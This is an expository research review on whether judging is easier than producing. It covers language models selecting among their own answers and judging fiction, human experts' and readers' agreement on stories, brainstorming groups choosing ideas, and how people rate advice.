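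Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept the variation modest, so that every candidate would be a likely output of the model. Their strongest models also had little room to improve. GPT-4-turbo got 93.6% of the mathematics problems right when one of its answers was picked at random, so no judge could have added more than 6.4 points. The 0.7 points it did add may be a respectable share of that.

Similarity between answers can't explain LLaMA-2 7B's result on trivia. If its answers had all been alike, its score would have stayed near 37.1% whichever one it chose. The score fell to 20.2%, so the answers did differ and the model tended to pick the wrong ones. Part of the fall may have occurred because Jiang and colleagues gave the model the worst candidate's score whenever its verdict was unreadable, though they say such verdicts were often under 5% of the total.

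Jiang and colleagues suggest that training explains their result, since most language models learn by predicting the next word, which resembles producing more than judging. To test this, they ran two FLAN models, which had instead learned mainly by restoring damaged text. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on trivia and 6.0 on TruthfulQA from choosing among its own answers, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. On MT-Bench, their scores changed by −0.06 and +0.16, but both scored only about 2 out of 10, so they probably had few good responses to choose from.

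Jiang and colleagues warn that the FLAN models differ from the others in more than their training objective, including their data. Later researchers also found a clear judging advantage for facts in four families of models trained to predict the next word, so that kind of training does not rule one out.

### Facts a model can recognise before it can recall them

Davidson and colleagues controlled what the models had read by inventing facts, 25 in each of six subject areas. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences stating each fact, trained eight open models on those sentences, and tested the models as training went on. To test production, they asked a model to name the cure. To test judgement, they asked it whether a named substance was the cure, using the true answer in one version of the question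 and a false one in the other, so that a model that always said yes would score 50%.

In every family, the models could tell the true answer from the false one before they could produce it. With more training, they became as good at producing the answer as at recognising it, except for the smallest Phi-4 model.

Davidson and colleagues then continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise those facts declined gradually and levelled off well above their ability to state them.

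In the last experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences so that the answer changed. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to judge, they endorsed both the new answer and the old one. This is understandable, because no training sentence stated that the old answer was now false. It is still a serious fault in a judge, because accepting two incompatible answers doesn't help anyone choose between them.

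Current models show some ability to recognise correct answers they can't produce. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, released in 2026, for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, for an average judging accuracy of 84%. The 50% and 84% aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost no scores. If the model could judge only by recalling the score, it would be right on the half it could recall and guess on the rest, for a total of 75%. The extra 9 points are a fair estimate of what recognition added.

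More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how well the models produced or judged answers overall, though it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. The models were also worse at rejecting wrong answers that were close to correct. For example, when asked whether a song had held a certain chart position in a given week, they were less likely to reject the song that had held it a week earlier or later than to reject another top-ten song.

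The near misses help to reconcile these results with LLaMA-2 7B's bad choices on trivia. A model's wrong answers are ones it already rates as plausible, some of them with high confidence, so they may be among the hardest mistakes for it to detect.

### Judging items one at a time, or listing them all

Producing can also mean listing every acceptable answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "has at least eight letters". They asked whether each word fitted the rule, one word at a time, and in a separate run asked for a list of all the words that did. They scored both with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when wrong words are included or right ones are left out.

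The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.60 when judging and 0.26 when listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 and 0.67, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 and 0.88. At least three of the Qwen2.5 models knew the rule, because when Chen and colleagues asked them to write it as a short program and then ran it, the results scored 0.98 or higher.

The judge's task was easier in a way unrelated to insight, because it answered fifteen small questions while the lister had to produce everything in one go without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.8 reason, so they could work through the words one by one, GPT-5.1's listing score rose to 0.98 and Opus 4.8's to 0.96, and the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared. On this task, the judging advantage was mostly a difference in effort.

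It also matters that the fifteen words were given, so a good judge can produce a good list by judging each word and writing down the ones it accepts. This would not work for short stories, because nobody can give a judge every possible story. Chen and colleagues came closer to that case by asking for every word that could express a given meaning. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.79 when judging suggested words and 0.19 when coming up with them. But they scored answers against a dictionary database that leaves out some genuine synonyms, so the model lost marks for correct words the database lacked, and they do not base any comparison on this result.

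In a harder programming task, the models wrote the tests that decide whether other people's code is correct. When the Qwen2.5 models judged programs one by one, they scored between 0.74 and 0.90. The tests they wrote caught at least 94% of faulty programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones, largely because the expected outputs were wrong or they included requirements that were not in the brief. GPT-5.1's tests accepted 36% of correct programs and Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. With reasoning turned on, the gap between judging programs and writing tests shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 for Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.1 showed no improvement.

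A rubric for stories could have the same fault, because it has to accept every good piece, including kinds its author didn't think of. Missing items are also hard to notice. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models spotted a wrong item six to seven times as often as a missing one.

### Why some researchers find an advantage

Judging has the clearest advantage over producing in tests where the model checks one candidate against a fact or a rule. The true answer is supplied, and the model only has to recognise it. The advantage shrinks, and can reverse, when the alternatives are the model's own mistakes or are subtly wrong. Researchers who choose which wrong answers to include can therefore strongly affect the result, even unintentionally.

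Training a model to judge probably matters too. Saunders and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both had models choose among their own outputs, but only Saunders and colleagues found a consistent gain. Their models had learned from human verdicts on the same kind of summary, while Jiang and colleagues used general-purpose models with two or three examples in the prompt. The tasks and the models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, Li and colleagues improved a model's judgement of style by 10 points without any human labels, which suggests that a model's ability to judge can be improved.

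In Jiang and colleagues' tests, stronger models were generally better at choosing among their own answers, and the largest losses came from the weaker LLaMA-2 models. This gives some reason to expect newer models to gain more. But even the best models they tested gained only a point or two on tasks with known answers, and the 2026 experiments on facts, word lists and code don't include choosing between two good pieces of prose.

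In these studies of open-ended work, models trained to choose among their own summaries picked ones that labellers rated above the models' average, though the labellers missed most of the hidden flaws. Models without this training showed no detectable gain from choosing among their own responses to a mix of instructions, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 could nearly always tell a sentence it had rewritten as a joke from the plain original.

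## Judging fiction and other prose

Studies of judging prose use professional writers, ordinary readers and language models as judges, and check each group's judgments against the others'. Two studies can therefore reach opposite results because they checked their judges against different people. None of the studies in this section had the same people write and judge to the same brief, so they show how well people judge prose but not whether people judge it better than they write it. Only the tests on models come close to testing the accuracy claim.

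### How far professional writers agree

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, took 12 short stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. The models tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand their drafts to within 200 words of the original. Eight creative-writing experts helped devise 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the fictional world is believable to the senses. Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers with graduate degrees, applied the tests to the 48 stories without knowing who wrote them. Three of the ten read each story, spending about half an hour on it.

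The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group of four 89% of the time.

The experts agreed much less about the individual tests. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.41, ranging from 0.27 on whether a story was coherent to 0.66 on its rhetorical complexity. The experts' counts of how many tests a story passed correlated at 0.69, which is high, but every group contained one professional story and three by chatbots of 2023. The experts could tell excellent stories from poor ones, but the study didn't test whether they would agree on the order of four *New Yorker* stories, which is a harder question.

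The experts also attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, so some may have given a story a lower mark because they recognised its source. Chakrabarty and colleagues think the features that gave the stories away were real faults. The experts complained of endings that kept growing in scope, meaningless metaphors and dialogue with no subtext.

Professionals may find it easier to agree when they only have to choose the better of two stories. The three annotators whom Motwani and colleagues hired agreed on 77% to 85% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.55. Each pair contained one story from a small model and one from the same model after further training, and the annotators tended to prefer the trained model. Two people who each chose that side 70% of the time at random would agree on 58% of pairs, so the raw percentages overstate how much taste the annotators shared. A judge model that sometimes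 disagrees with one professional is not necessarily wrong, since two professionals disagreed on about one pair in five.

Human agreement can also be weaker than a results table suggests. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026), three people assessed 50 stories that models had written to connect a given opening and ending. The individual annotators matched the panel's majority 75.3%, 74.7% and 87.0% of the time, but these figures are inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. If the verdicts were yes or no, three people deciding by coin toss would each match their majority 75% of the time. The percentages would then imply that all three annotators agreed on about 37% of verdicts, compared with 25% for coin tosses. A judge made of three GPT-4o agents that discussed each story matched the majority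 83.0% of the time. It had no vote, so its score is more impressive than the same figure for an annotator, although a judge can also score well if most stories get the same verdict.

### Judge models against professional writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 apply the 14 tests, telling each model to list relevant evidence from the story before answering. The models' kappas against the experts' majority verdicts averaged 0.016, 0.035 and −0.006. GPT-4's best result was 0.31, on originality of thought. These models could write stories that passed up to 30% of the tests, but they could not identify which stories passed. Using them to pick the best of several drafts would have worked about as well as picking one at random.

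All three models are long out of date, but the next generation did not do much better. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five collections of writing into 4,729 pairs. Experts had judged which piece was better in about 59% of the pairs, and crowd workers had judged the rest. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored between slightly below 50% and a few points above it. They did worst on pairs that set AI writing against human writing, where such models tend to favour the AI writing.

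The researchers then trained their own judges on professional edits. In an earlier project, writers had edited 1,282 AI-written passages of 150 to 400 words, and the researchers assumed that each edited passage was better than its original. This is an inexpensive way to collect expert opinion, because writers express a preference with every edit. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the best judge chose correctly on 74% of the benchmark.

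Nine experienced writers then compared AI-written passages that this judge had scored. The writers and the judge preferred the same passage 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the judge's scores differed by more than one point on its ten-point scale. A user can therefore trust the judge's preference more when its scores are further apart.

Every training pair was an AI passage and the same passage after a professional had edited it, so the judge may mainly have learned to spot the habits of unedited AI prose. That is useful for choosing among AI drafts but may help much less in choosing between two good stories by people. Only 300 of the benchmark's 4,729 pairs compared two pieces of human writing.

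### Predicting what readers will vote for

Expert verdicts are expensive, and Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used readers' votes instead. Their stories came from a Reddit forum, r/WritingPrompts, where people post short fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. Raw votes are a poor measure of quality, so the researchers filtered the stories and pairs in several steps:

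- They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, because small counts are noisy, and stories that were very short or very long.
- They paired stories written to the same prompt and kept only pairs whose votes differed by at least 25%.
- They required the more popular story to be the later one, since older stories have had longer to collect votes.
- They removed pairs until the more popular story was shorter as often as it was longer. Before this step, it was the longer one in 65% of pairs.

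The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories posted since January 2023, averaging 550 words. The strongest off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more popular story 73% of the time. Several other leading models of early 2025 scored about 70%, while small open models scored 58% to 66%.

Fein and colleagues also trained judges on 43,827 pairs of older stories, and the best reached 78%. These judges were far smaller than Claude, with at most about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In this study, training on examples of what readers liked helped more than model size did.

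One type of trained judge named the better story straight away, while another wrote out its reasoning first. The first type was right about 78% of the time and the second 72%, though larger versions of the second reached 74%. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgements of narrative. But the reasoning judges had learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which picked the more popular story only 70% of the time when it judged for itself. Copying a weaker judge's explanations may have lowered their accuracy, so the result doesn't show that reasoning always harms judgements of fiction. Off-the-shelf judges were more often right when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference.

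DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on the Reddit stories but was within a few points of chance on the benchmark built mostly from expert verdicts. Its preferences may be closer to those of Reddit readers than to those of professional writers. The benchmark also contains many pairs with AI writing, whereas the Reddit test compares only stories that people posted, so a preference for AI prose could also explain the gap. The two studies don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

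Fein and colleagues tested the trained judge on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the judge ranked them, and 46 crowd workers compared its favourite with its least favourite. The workers preferred the judge's favourite 57% of the time and its least favourite 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance.

### What an accuracy of 73% would gain

Solved for the correlation, Dunlap's formula gives

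r = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.1%, this is sin(π × 0.231), or about 0.66. The best of eight random draws from a bell curve lies 1.42 standard deviations above the average. If the drafts have a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale of reader preference, as in the earlier example, the expected gain from having Claude choose the best of eight is

0.66 × 1.42 × 10 ≈ 9.4 points

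A perfect judge would gain 14.2 points. The table applies the same arithmetic to other judges in the study.

| Judge | Correct on Reddit pairs | Implied correlation | Implied gain, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% | 0.47 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% | 0.59 | 8.4 |
| Trained judge, with written reasoning | 72% | 0.64 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% | 0.66 | 9.4 |
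| Trained judge, verdict only | 78% | 0.77 | 11.0 |

These gains are probably too high, because the formula assumes random pairs and the researchers had removed the close ones. If they had removed the closest third of all pairs, a judge with a correlation of only 0.5 would score about 73%, and its best-of-eight gain would be 7.1 points instead of 9.4. Noise in the votes, however, lowers the estimated gains.

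The drop is much larger when the judge has to choose among drafts by an AI model. The highest and lowest of 64 draws from a bell curve are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, so readers should easily tell a judge's favourite from its least favourite if its scores track what they like. Crowd workers who expressed a preference chose the favourite only 58% of the time. That rate implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between the trained judge's scores and an individual reader's liking. Individual readers have their own tastes, so the correlation with the average reader must be higher. If one reader's liking correlates 0.3 with the average reader's, the judge's correlation with the average is about 0.2. Its best-of-eight gain would then be about 3 points rather than 11.

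This is a rough estimate from one small experiment, but a fall of that kind is plausible because the Reddit stories came from people of very different ability, whereas an AI model's 64 answers to one prompt may be much alike. Someone who plans to generate eight drafts and keep one needs a judge that has proved accurate on drafts from the same source, since accuracy on stories by different people is a poor substitute.

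### A small model choosing among its own stories

Motwani and colleagues tested this kind of choice directly. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared their own stories in pairs and kept the winner. GPT-5.2 then compared the winner with five held-out stories for the same prompt. A story chosen at random should win about half of these comparisons.

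The self-selected stories won more than half the time even when the model had only two to choose from. Their win rate rose steadily with the number of candidates, and at every number it was higher for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. This is the clearest sign so far of a language model judging fiction better than it produces it. By contrast, the models that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2024 gained nothing detectable from choosing among their own responses to open-ended instructions. The Qwen models were newer, and they made many separate comparisons between stories instead of picking from a full list.

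The rise with more candidates is weak evidence, because any judge slightly better than chance would produce it. The effect of model size is more interesting, but it comes from only two models, and the larger one may have gained more because its stories varied more, not because it judged better.

The experiment's main limitation is that GPT-5.2 was the judge. The results show that a small Qwen model tends to pick the stories that GPT-5.2 also prefers. Both models might be responding to quality, or both might favor tidy plots and familiar phrasing that readers don't care about. No person compared the self-selected stories with random ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would notice any improvement or how large it would be for them.

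The annotators' preference for the trained model is some indirect evidence that such comparisons are related to what people like, because its training rewarded the stories that a Qwen model had favoured in them. But the training also used 13 criteria that the researchers had written, introduced one at a time, so the preference isn't due to Qwen's judgement alone. Crowd workers in the Reddit study saw little difference between the stories that a well-trained judge ranked first and last, which is a reason for caution.

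### Signs that a judge of prose is failing

A preference for length is the easiest fault to detect in a judge. You can check for it by testing the judge only on pairs where the better piece is shorter. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs for length, someone who always chose the longer story would have been right 65% of the time. They trained one judge on unbalanced pairs, and it preferred the longer story in most cases. Its accuracy levelled off at 70% on the balanced test, even though it had more than 20 times as many training pairs. Motwani and colleagues found no significant preference for longer or shorter stories among their human annotators.

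Polish is harder to separate from quality, because good prose is often polished. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed one language model two versions of a restaurant scene, one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and one written by AI. The model chose the AI version, praising its emotional depth and smooth flow, and criticised Ernaux's as literal and fragmented. One example can't show how often this happens, but the low scores on pairs of AI and human writing suggest that it isn't rare. The model's reasons would also fit almost any two passages, so they are weak evidence that its verdict depended on what these passages contain.

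Familiar style may mislead models for a related reason. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of professional short stories and compared each author's next sentence with the one the model wrote. The authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising, measured by the model's own estimate of how likely each word was. A model naturally assigns high probability to its own sentences, but the gap remained on measures designed to remove that advantage. More surprising writing also tended to get higher quality scores, with diminishing returns at the extremes.

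A judge that favours sentences it would have written will therefore tend to mark down good fiction. This is an inference, because Sui measured writing, not judging, but other research cited in the paper found that models learn a preference for predictable text from human ratings. People can test a judge for this preference by giving it pairs in which the better story is the stranger one.

Experts and lay readers may also disagree, so a judge can match one group but not the other. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe earlier work in which English teachers could tell model-written stories from human ones, while screened crowd workers struggled to. In another study they cite, untrained readers distinguished GPT-3's writing from people's no better than chance. Identifying the author is a different task from judging quality, but these results do suggest that lay readers miss things experts see.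 By 2023, an estimated 33% to 46% of crowd workers were also using language models to do their tasks, so a study that compares a model with lay readers recruited online may be partly comparing it with another model.

Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what fiction is for. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they found that the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. The experts who assessed the *New Yorker* stories looked for subtext, complex characters and endings that leave room for interpretation. The people who devised these criteria came from literary fiction, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may undervalue other traditions. A model trained on Reddit votes could choose well for a humour site and badly for a literary magazine, so an editor should test it against her own readers' preferences.

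## Choosing among designs and product ideas

Design teams usually produce many ideas and then keep a few. A film studio may read several hundred plot summaries to develop a handful, and a company branding a new product may commission dozens of alternatives. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, observe that such an organisation would rather have 20 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 21 good ones. A manufacturer would prefer the opposite, because it has to sell everything it makes.

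Girotra and colleagues name four things that determine how good the kept ideas are: the average quality of the pool, the number of ideas in it, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell which are best. If the group cannot tell which ideas are best, a larger or more varied pool does not improve the ones it keeps.

Brainstorming is based on the assumption that people can recognise good ideas. Alex Osborn, the advertising man who popularised the method in the 1950s, told groups to produce as many ideas as possible and save criticism for later, so that some of the ideas would be excellent. Psychologists later confirmed that people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, but few checked whether anyone then chose the good ones.

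### Brainstormers who chose average ideas

Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) did check this in *Productivity is not enough*. Rietzschel's doctoral dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), describes the experiment in detail. Groups of three psychology students in Amsterdam thought up ways to improve teaching in their department and then ranked their four best ideas. Some groups worked together in one room. In the others, each student worked alone and chose from their own list, and Rietzschel pooled the results.

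A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 on originality and on feasibility, the two qualities that creativity researchers usually require of a good idea. Using hypnosis to help students concentrate scored high on originality, and teaching in smaller groups scored low. A second rater scored a tenth of the ideas and mostly agreed with the first.

The students who worked alone produced 57 ideas per group, against 27 for those who worked together. They also had about three times as many good ideas (13 against 4), counting an idea as good if it beat the study's average on both originality and feasibility. But the ideas they chose were no better. The groups that worked together chose ideas averaging 1.55 for originality from a pool averaging 1.40, and the students who worked alone chose ideas averaging 1.50 from a pool averaging 1.56. In both cases, the chosen ideas did not differ significantly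 from the pool in originality or feasibility.

The correlations are also roughly what one would expect if the students had chosen at random. The number of good ideas in a group's pool had almost no relation to the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of the ideas it chose. The pool's average originality did predict the originality of the choices (0.32), and its average feasibility predicted their feasibility (0.41).

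However, the ideas may have differed little in originality. They averaged only 1.49 on the five-point scale, so most scored near the bottom. Nobody had told the students what "best" meant. Many of the recorded discussions focused on particular complaints about courses and teachers, so the students may have chosen ideas that addressed those complaints.

Rietzschel tested this second explanation with 30 more students. Each picked four ideas from a list that another student had produced. He told half of them to choose for originality and feasibility, and the other half to choose the best ideas. The first group reported relying on originality far more (3.79 against 1.67 out of 5), but the ideas they chose were no more original than the average idea on their lists. The sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement, but the result suggests that attachment to one's own ideas was not the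 only problem, since these students were choosing among someone else's. The later paper *Creativity* (2019) had people choose the most creative idea from their own lists and from other people's, and found no improvement on the average idea in either case.

### Design students choosing their own best products

People with training in design might choose better. Girotra and colleagues recruited 44 students from an advanced product design course, all of whom had practised brainstorming, and asked them for ideas for new sports products or new products for student rooms. The students worked in groups of four, and each student took part in two processes. In the team process, the group produced ideas together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid process, students worked alone for 10 minutes and ranked their own ideas, then spent 20 minutes together sharing them and adding more. After each process, the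 group had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas and rank them.

The groups produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated the ideas' commercial value from 1 to 10, with at least 20 students rating each idea. A bin that reduces the smell of rubbish got one of the better averages (6.5), while a foldable table that attaches to a toilet got 3.8 and a system for reading in the shower got 3.2. A separate panel of 88 college students, the intended customers, rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

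The hybrid process produced 28 ideas per group, against 12, and they were slightly better on average. The difference in quality was larger among the best ideas. The table gives the averages, adjusted for differences between groups and between raters.

| Process and yardstick | All ideas | The five the panel rated highest | Ideas the students favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, business value | 4.52 | 5.18 | 4.77 |
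| Hybrid, business value | 4.79 | 6.03 | 4.63 |
| Team, likelihood of purchase | 4.58 | 5.30 | 4.63 |
| Hybrid, likelihood of purchase | 4.93 | 6.20 | 4.95 |

The hybrid groups' best available ideas scored 0.85 points higher on business value, but the ideas they chose had no such lead. Girotra and colleagues attribute this to noisy selection.

The last column needs caution, though. It is based on 5,720 business-value ratings, which at about 20 per idea would cover some 280 ideas, but 22 sessions with five favourites each would give only 110. The column may include the ideas that students ranked while working alone, and if it covers most of what the hybrid groups produced, its average will necessarily be close to the overall average. The middle column is probably too high, because the same ratings were used to pick the five best ideas and to score them.

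The students' rankings are better evidence. Girotra and colleagues correlated them with the panels' ratings and got 0.16 for business value and 0.18 for likelihood of purchase under the hybrid process. The team correlations were 0.08 and 0.10, neither distinguishable from zero. Given two ideas, the hybrid rankings put the better one ahead about 56% or 57% of the time, and the team rankings about 53%. Noise in the panels' ratings cannot account for much of the weakness of these correlations. Even if half the variation in the business-value ratings were chance, correcting for it would raise the hybrid correlation only from 0.16 to about 0.23.

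The correlations may still understate how well the students could tell their good ideas from their bad ones, because a group's five favourites probably vary less in quality than its ideas as a whole.

Working as a group seems to have made the judging worse. Students' individual rankings predicted the panels' ratings better than the groups' agreed rankings did. Girotra and colleagues suggest some reasons: people favour ideas they helped to create, heavily discussed ideas feel important, and high-status members sway the rest. They did not test these reasons separately.

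### What sales could add

The panels in that experiment judged products that nobody had built. Sales are a more objective measure, but it is unusual to have records of both the original idea and its sales. Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, found such records at Quirky, a company whose online community proposed and helped develop household products. According to the American Marketing Association's *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter* (2017), they had two panels, one of consumers and one of experts in marketing and product development, rate the ideas behind 160 products from Quirky's shop. No one on either panel knew the products. The consumers rated how likely they were to buy each one, without seeing a price, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

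This design can test whether judging ideas early is worthwhile. Some people hold that a good product can't come from a poor idea. Others hold that an innovator with the right resources can create value from almost anything, which *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* calls the Midas hypothesis. If that hypothesis were true, even a perfect judge of raw ideas would add little, because the product's success would depend on the later work.

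Like most sales records, these cover only products that somebody chose to develop. Sales depend on the finished design as well as the idea, so a panel could rate an idea correctly and still wrongly predict how well the product would sell.

In all these studies people judged short written descriptions. Someone choosing between two posters or two versions of a web page can look at the finished design and may spot cramped text or a confusing layout at a glance, so we can't assume she judges as badly as the brainstormers did. But she would have to watch visitors use the page to learn whether they can find their way around it.

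### Failing to see quality, or wanting something else

People might choose average ideas because they cannot tell which ones are better, or because they can tell but care about something other than what the researchers measured. People who cannot tell choose more or less at random, whatever they are told to look for, whereas people with a different goal lean consistently in one direction and change their choices when asked for something else.

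Rietzschel tested this by giving 85 students the same 50 ideas for improving teaching, which he had selected to range from very unoriginal to very original and from impractical to easy. He told half the students to pick the four best ideas and the other half the four most creative. The table compares the ideas they picked with the full set, using scores from two trained raters.

| | Originality (1–5) | Feasibility (1–5) |
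|---|---|---|
| All 50 ideas | 2.18 | 2.94 |
| Chosen as "best" | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| Chosen as "most creative" | 2.78 | 2.79 |

The students asked to pick the "best" ideas chose less original ones than a random draw would have. An inability to recognise originality can't easily explain this, because people who can't see originality have no way to avoid it. Changing one word in the instructions raised the originality of the choices by 0.8 points, so these students could recognise original ideas when asked to. A questionnaire showed that "best" had meant appealing and feasible to them. Students who had tried harder to choose the best ideas had also tried harder to choose ideas they would like to see carried out (a correlation of 0.70) and feasible ones (0.64), and had cared less about originality (−0.40).

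Rietzschel also had half the students rate all 50 ideas for originality, feasibility and desirability before choosing. This should have helped if people chose badly because they had only skimmed the list, but it did not. The students' average ratings agreed closely with the trained raters' marks, at 0.87 for originality and 0.82 for feasibility. However, these are averages over 85 people, and each student may have been a much poorer judge. The choices are more convincing evidence of how well individuals judge quality, because each student made them alone.

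Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, summarize this research as showing that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. This preference explains the lost originality well, but it doesn't explain why the ideas that students chose as "best" were only 0.06 points more feasible than the full set, even though the students said that feasibility mattered to them. They may have cared more about which changes they wanted for themselves. The trained raters did not mark desirability, so their marks cannot show whether the students judged it well.

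Choosing feasible ideas isn't clearly a mistake, either. A head of department who asked for the best ideas might well prefer smaller classes to hypnosis. In publishing this work in 2010, Rietzschel and colleagues reported that telling people to choose creative or original ideas made their choices more original but lowered the rated effectiveness of those choices.

Some results still suggest that people are unable to choose well. In another of Rietzschel's experiments, 55 students produced ideas and then chose one. He told some of them that a good idea is both original and feasible, and he had some go through the whole list first, marking promising ideas or crossing out weak ones. None of this reliably improved their choices. Rietzschel's explanation is that students see the two criteria as opposed, so asking for both at once gives them no clear direction. He may be right, but with only about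 nine students in each condition, the experiment was too small to show that the instructions did nothing. In one condition, the chosen ideas averaged 2.80 for originality against 2.19 for the ideas produced. That gain was as large as the one that the word "creative" brought, but it was not statistically significant.

The product design students' results are stronger evidence of an inability to judge ideas. Two graduate students also rated the design students' ideas for feasibility, novelty, how specific the solution was, demand and overall value. After Girotra and colleagues discarded ratings on which the two disagreed by more than two points, the five ratings were highly correlated with one another and with both panels' scores. Someone who chose only for feasibility would therefore have tended to select ideas that were also novel and that customers wanted, so a preference for feasible ideas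 doesn't explain why the design students' rankings were close to chance.

The two failures call for different remedies. If a group keeps choosing safe ideas when unusual ones are wanted, an easy first step is to ask it to choose the most creative. If it still chooses no better than chance, more instructions are unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to ask other people, such as a panel of likely customers.

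People's satisfaction with their choices doesn't show which remedy they need. In the first Amsterdam experiment, groups that had worked together chose no better ideas than students who had worked alone, but they were more satisfied with their choices (7.4 against 6.6 out of 9). Among the 85 students who chose from the set of 50 ideas, those who picked the more original ideas were less satisfied with them than those who picked the "best" (3.8 against 4.3 out of 5).

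## Judging advice

A student picking the best idea for improving her course at least knows the course, but someone who asks for advice usually can't settle the question herself. She therefore has to judge the answer without the knowledge that would make judging it easy. Some advice is still easy to check, as when she has spent an hour looking for her glasses and a friend tells her they are on her head. But she can't check "take the permanent job" or "apologise first" this way, because she never sees how the other choice would have gone.

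Advice also differs from a story in that its value depends on what the recipient does with it. Sound advice can fail because the recipient misunderstands it or cannot carry it out, and vague advice can work because they already half knew what to do.

### Three yardsticks for one piece of advice

Suppose a runner with a sore knee asks how to train for a race two months away. Researchers could measure the quality of the reply by asking the runner how helpful it was, asking a physiotherapist whether it was right, or waiting to see how the knee and the race went.

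The runner's rating is the easiest to collect, and only she knows whether she understood the reply, though she can't tell whether the exercises suit her injury. The physiotherapist can, but he rates the advice as written, and the runner may skip the dull exercise that matters most. The outcome reflects what she actually did, but also luck, and many sore knees recover anyway. To separate the effect of the advice from natural recovery, researchers need many runners and a comparison group that received no advice.

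These measures can rank the same advice differently. The studies below mostly compare recipients' ratings with a measure closer to an outcome, and the two often don't match.

### More suggestions, higher ratings

Scores in a word game can be used to measure whether advice helps players improve. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) used a word game in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. Players had 60 seconds to find as many English words as they could by joining neighbouring tiles in a grid of 16 letters (Young, 2022, *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*).

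In the first study, more than 1,100 people played three rounds and then said whose advice they would like. Most chose the best players. To test whether the best players gave better advice, the researchers had 100 people play six rounds, write advice for future players and rate their own advice. Of another 2,085 people, some played one round, read the advice of a randomly chosen adviser and played five more, while the rest played six rounds without advice.

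According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, players did better after reading advice, but advice from the best performers helped no more, on average, than advice from anyone else. The best performers thought their advice was the best, and the people who read it agreed, although they didn't know how well their advisers had played. A study with darts gave similar results.

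To find out why, Levari and colleagues had two research assistants, who did not know the purpose of the study, code the advice for seven properties:

- how authoritative it sounded
- how easy it was to act on
- how articulate it was
- how obvious it was
- how many suggestions it contained
- how many things it told the player to do
- how many things it told the player not to do

The number of suggestions was the only feature of the advice that consistently predicted both how helpful people found the advice and how much they thought they had improved. That number did not correlate with how much the advice actually helped. The best players had written more suggestions, and readers took advice with more suggestions to be better.

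The missing correlation is fairly weak evidence. With 100 advisers and 2,085 players, each person's advice can have had no more than about 20 readers on average, and their scores also varied for other reasons. The estimates of how much each piece helped are therefore noisy, which weakens any correlation. The pieces may also have been about equally useful. The comparison between the best performers and everyone else is more reliable because it averages over many advisers. Still, readers perceived differences in benefit that did not show up in the scores.

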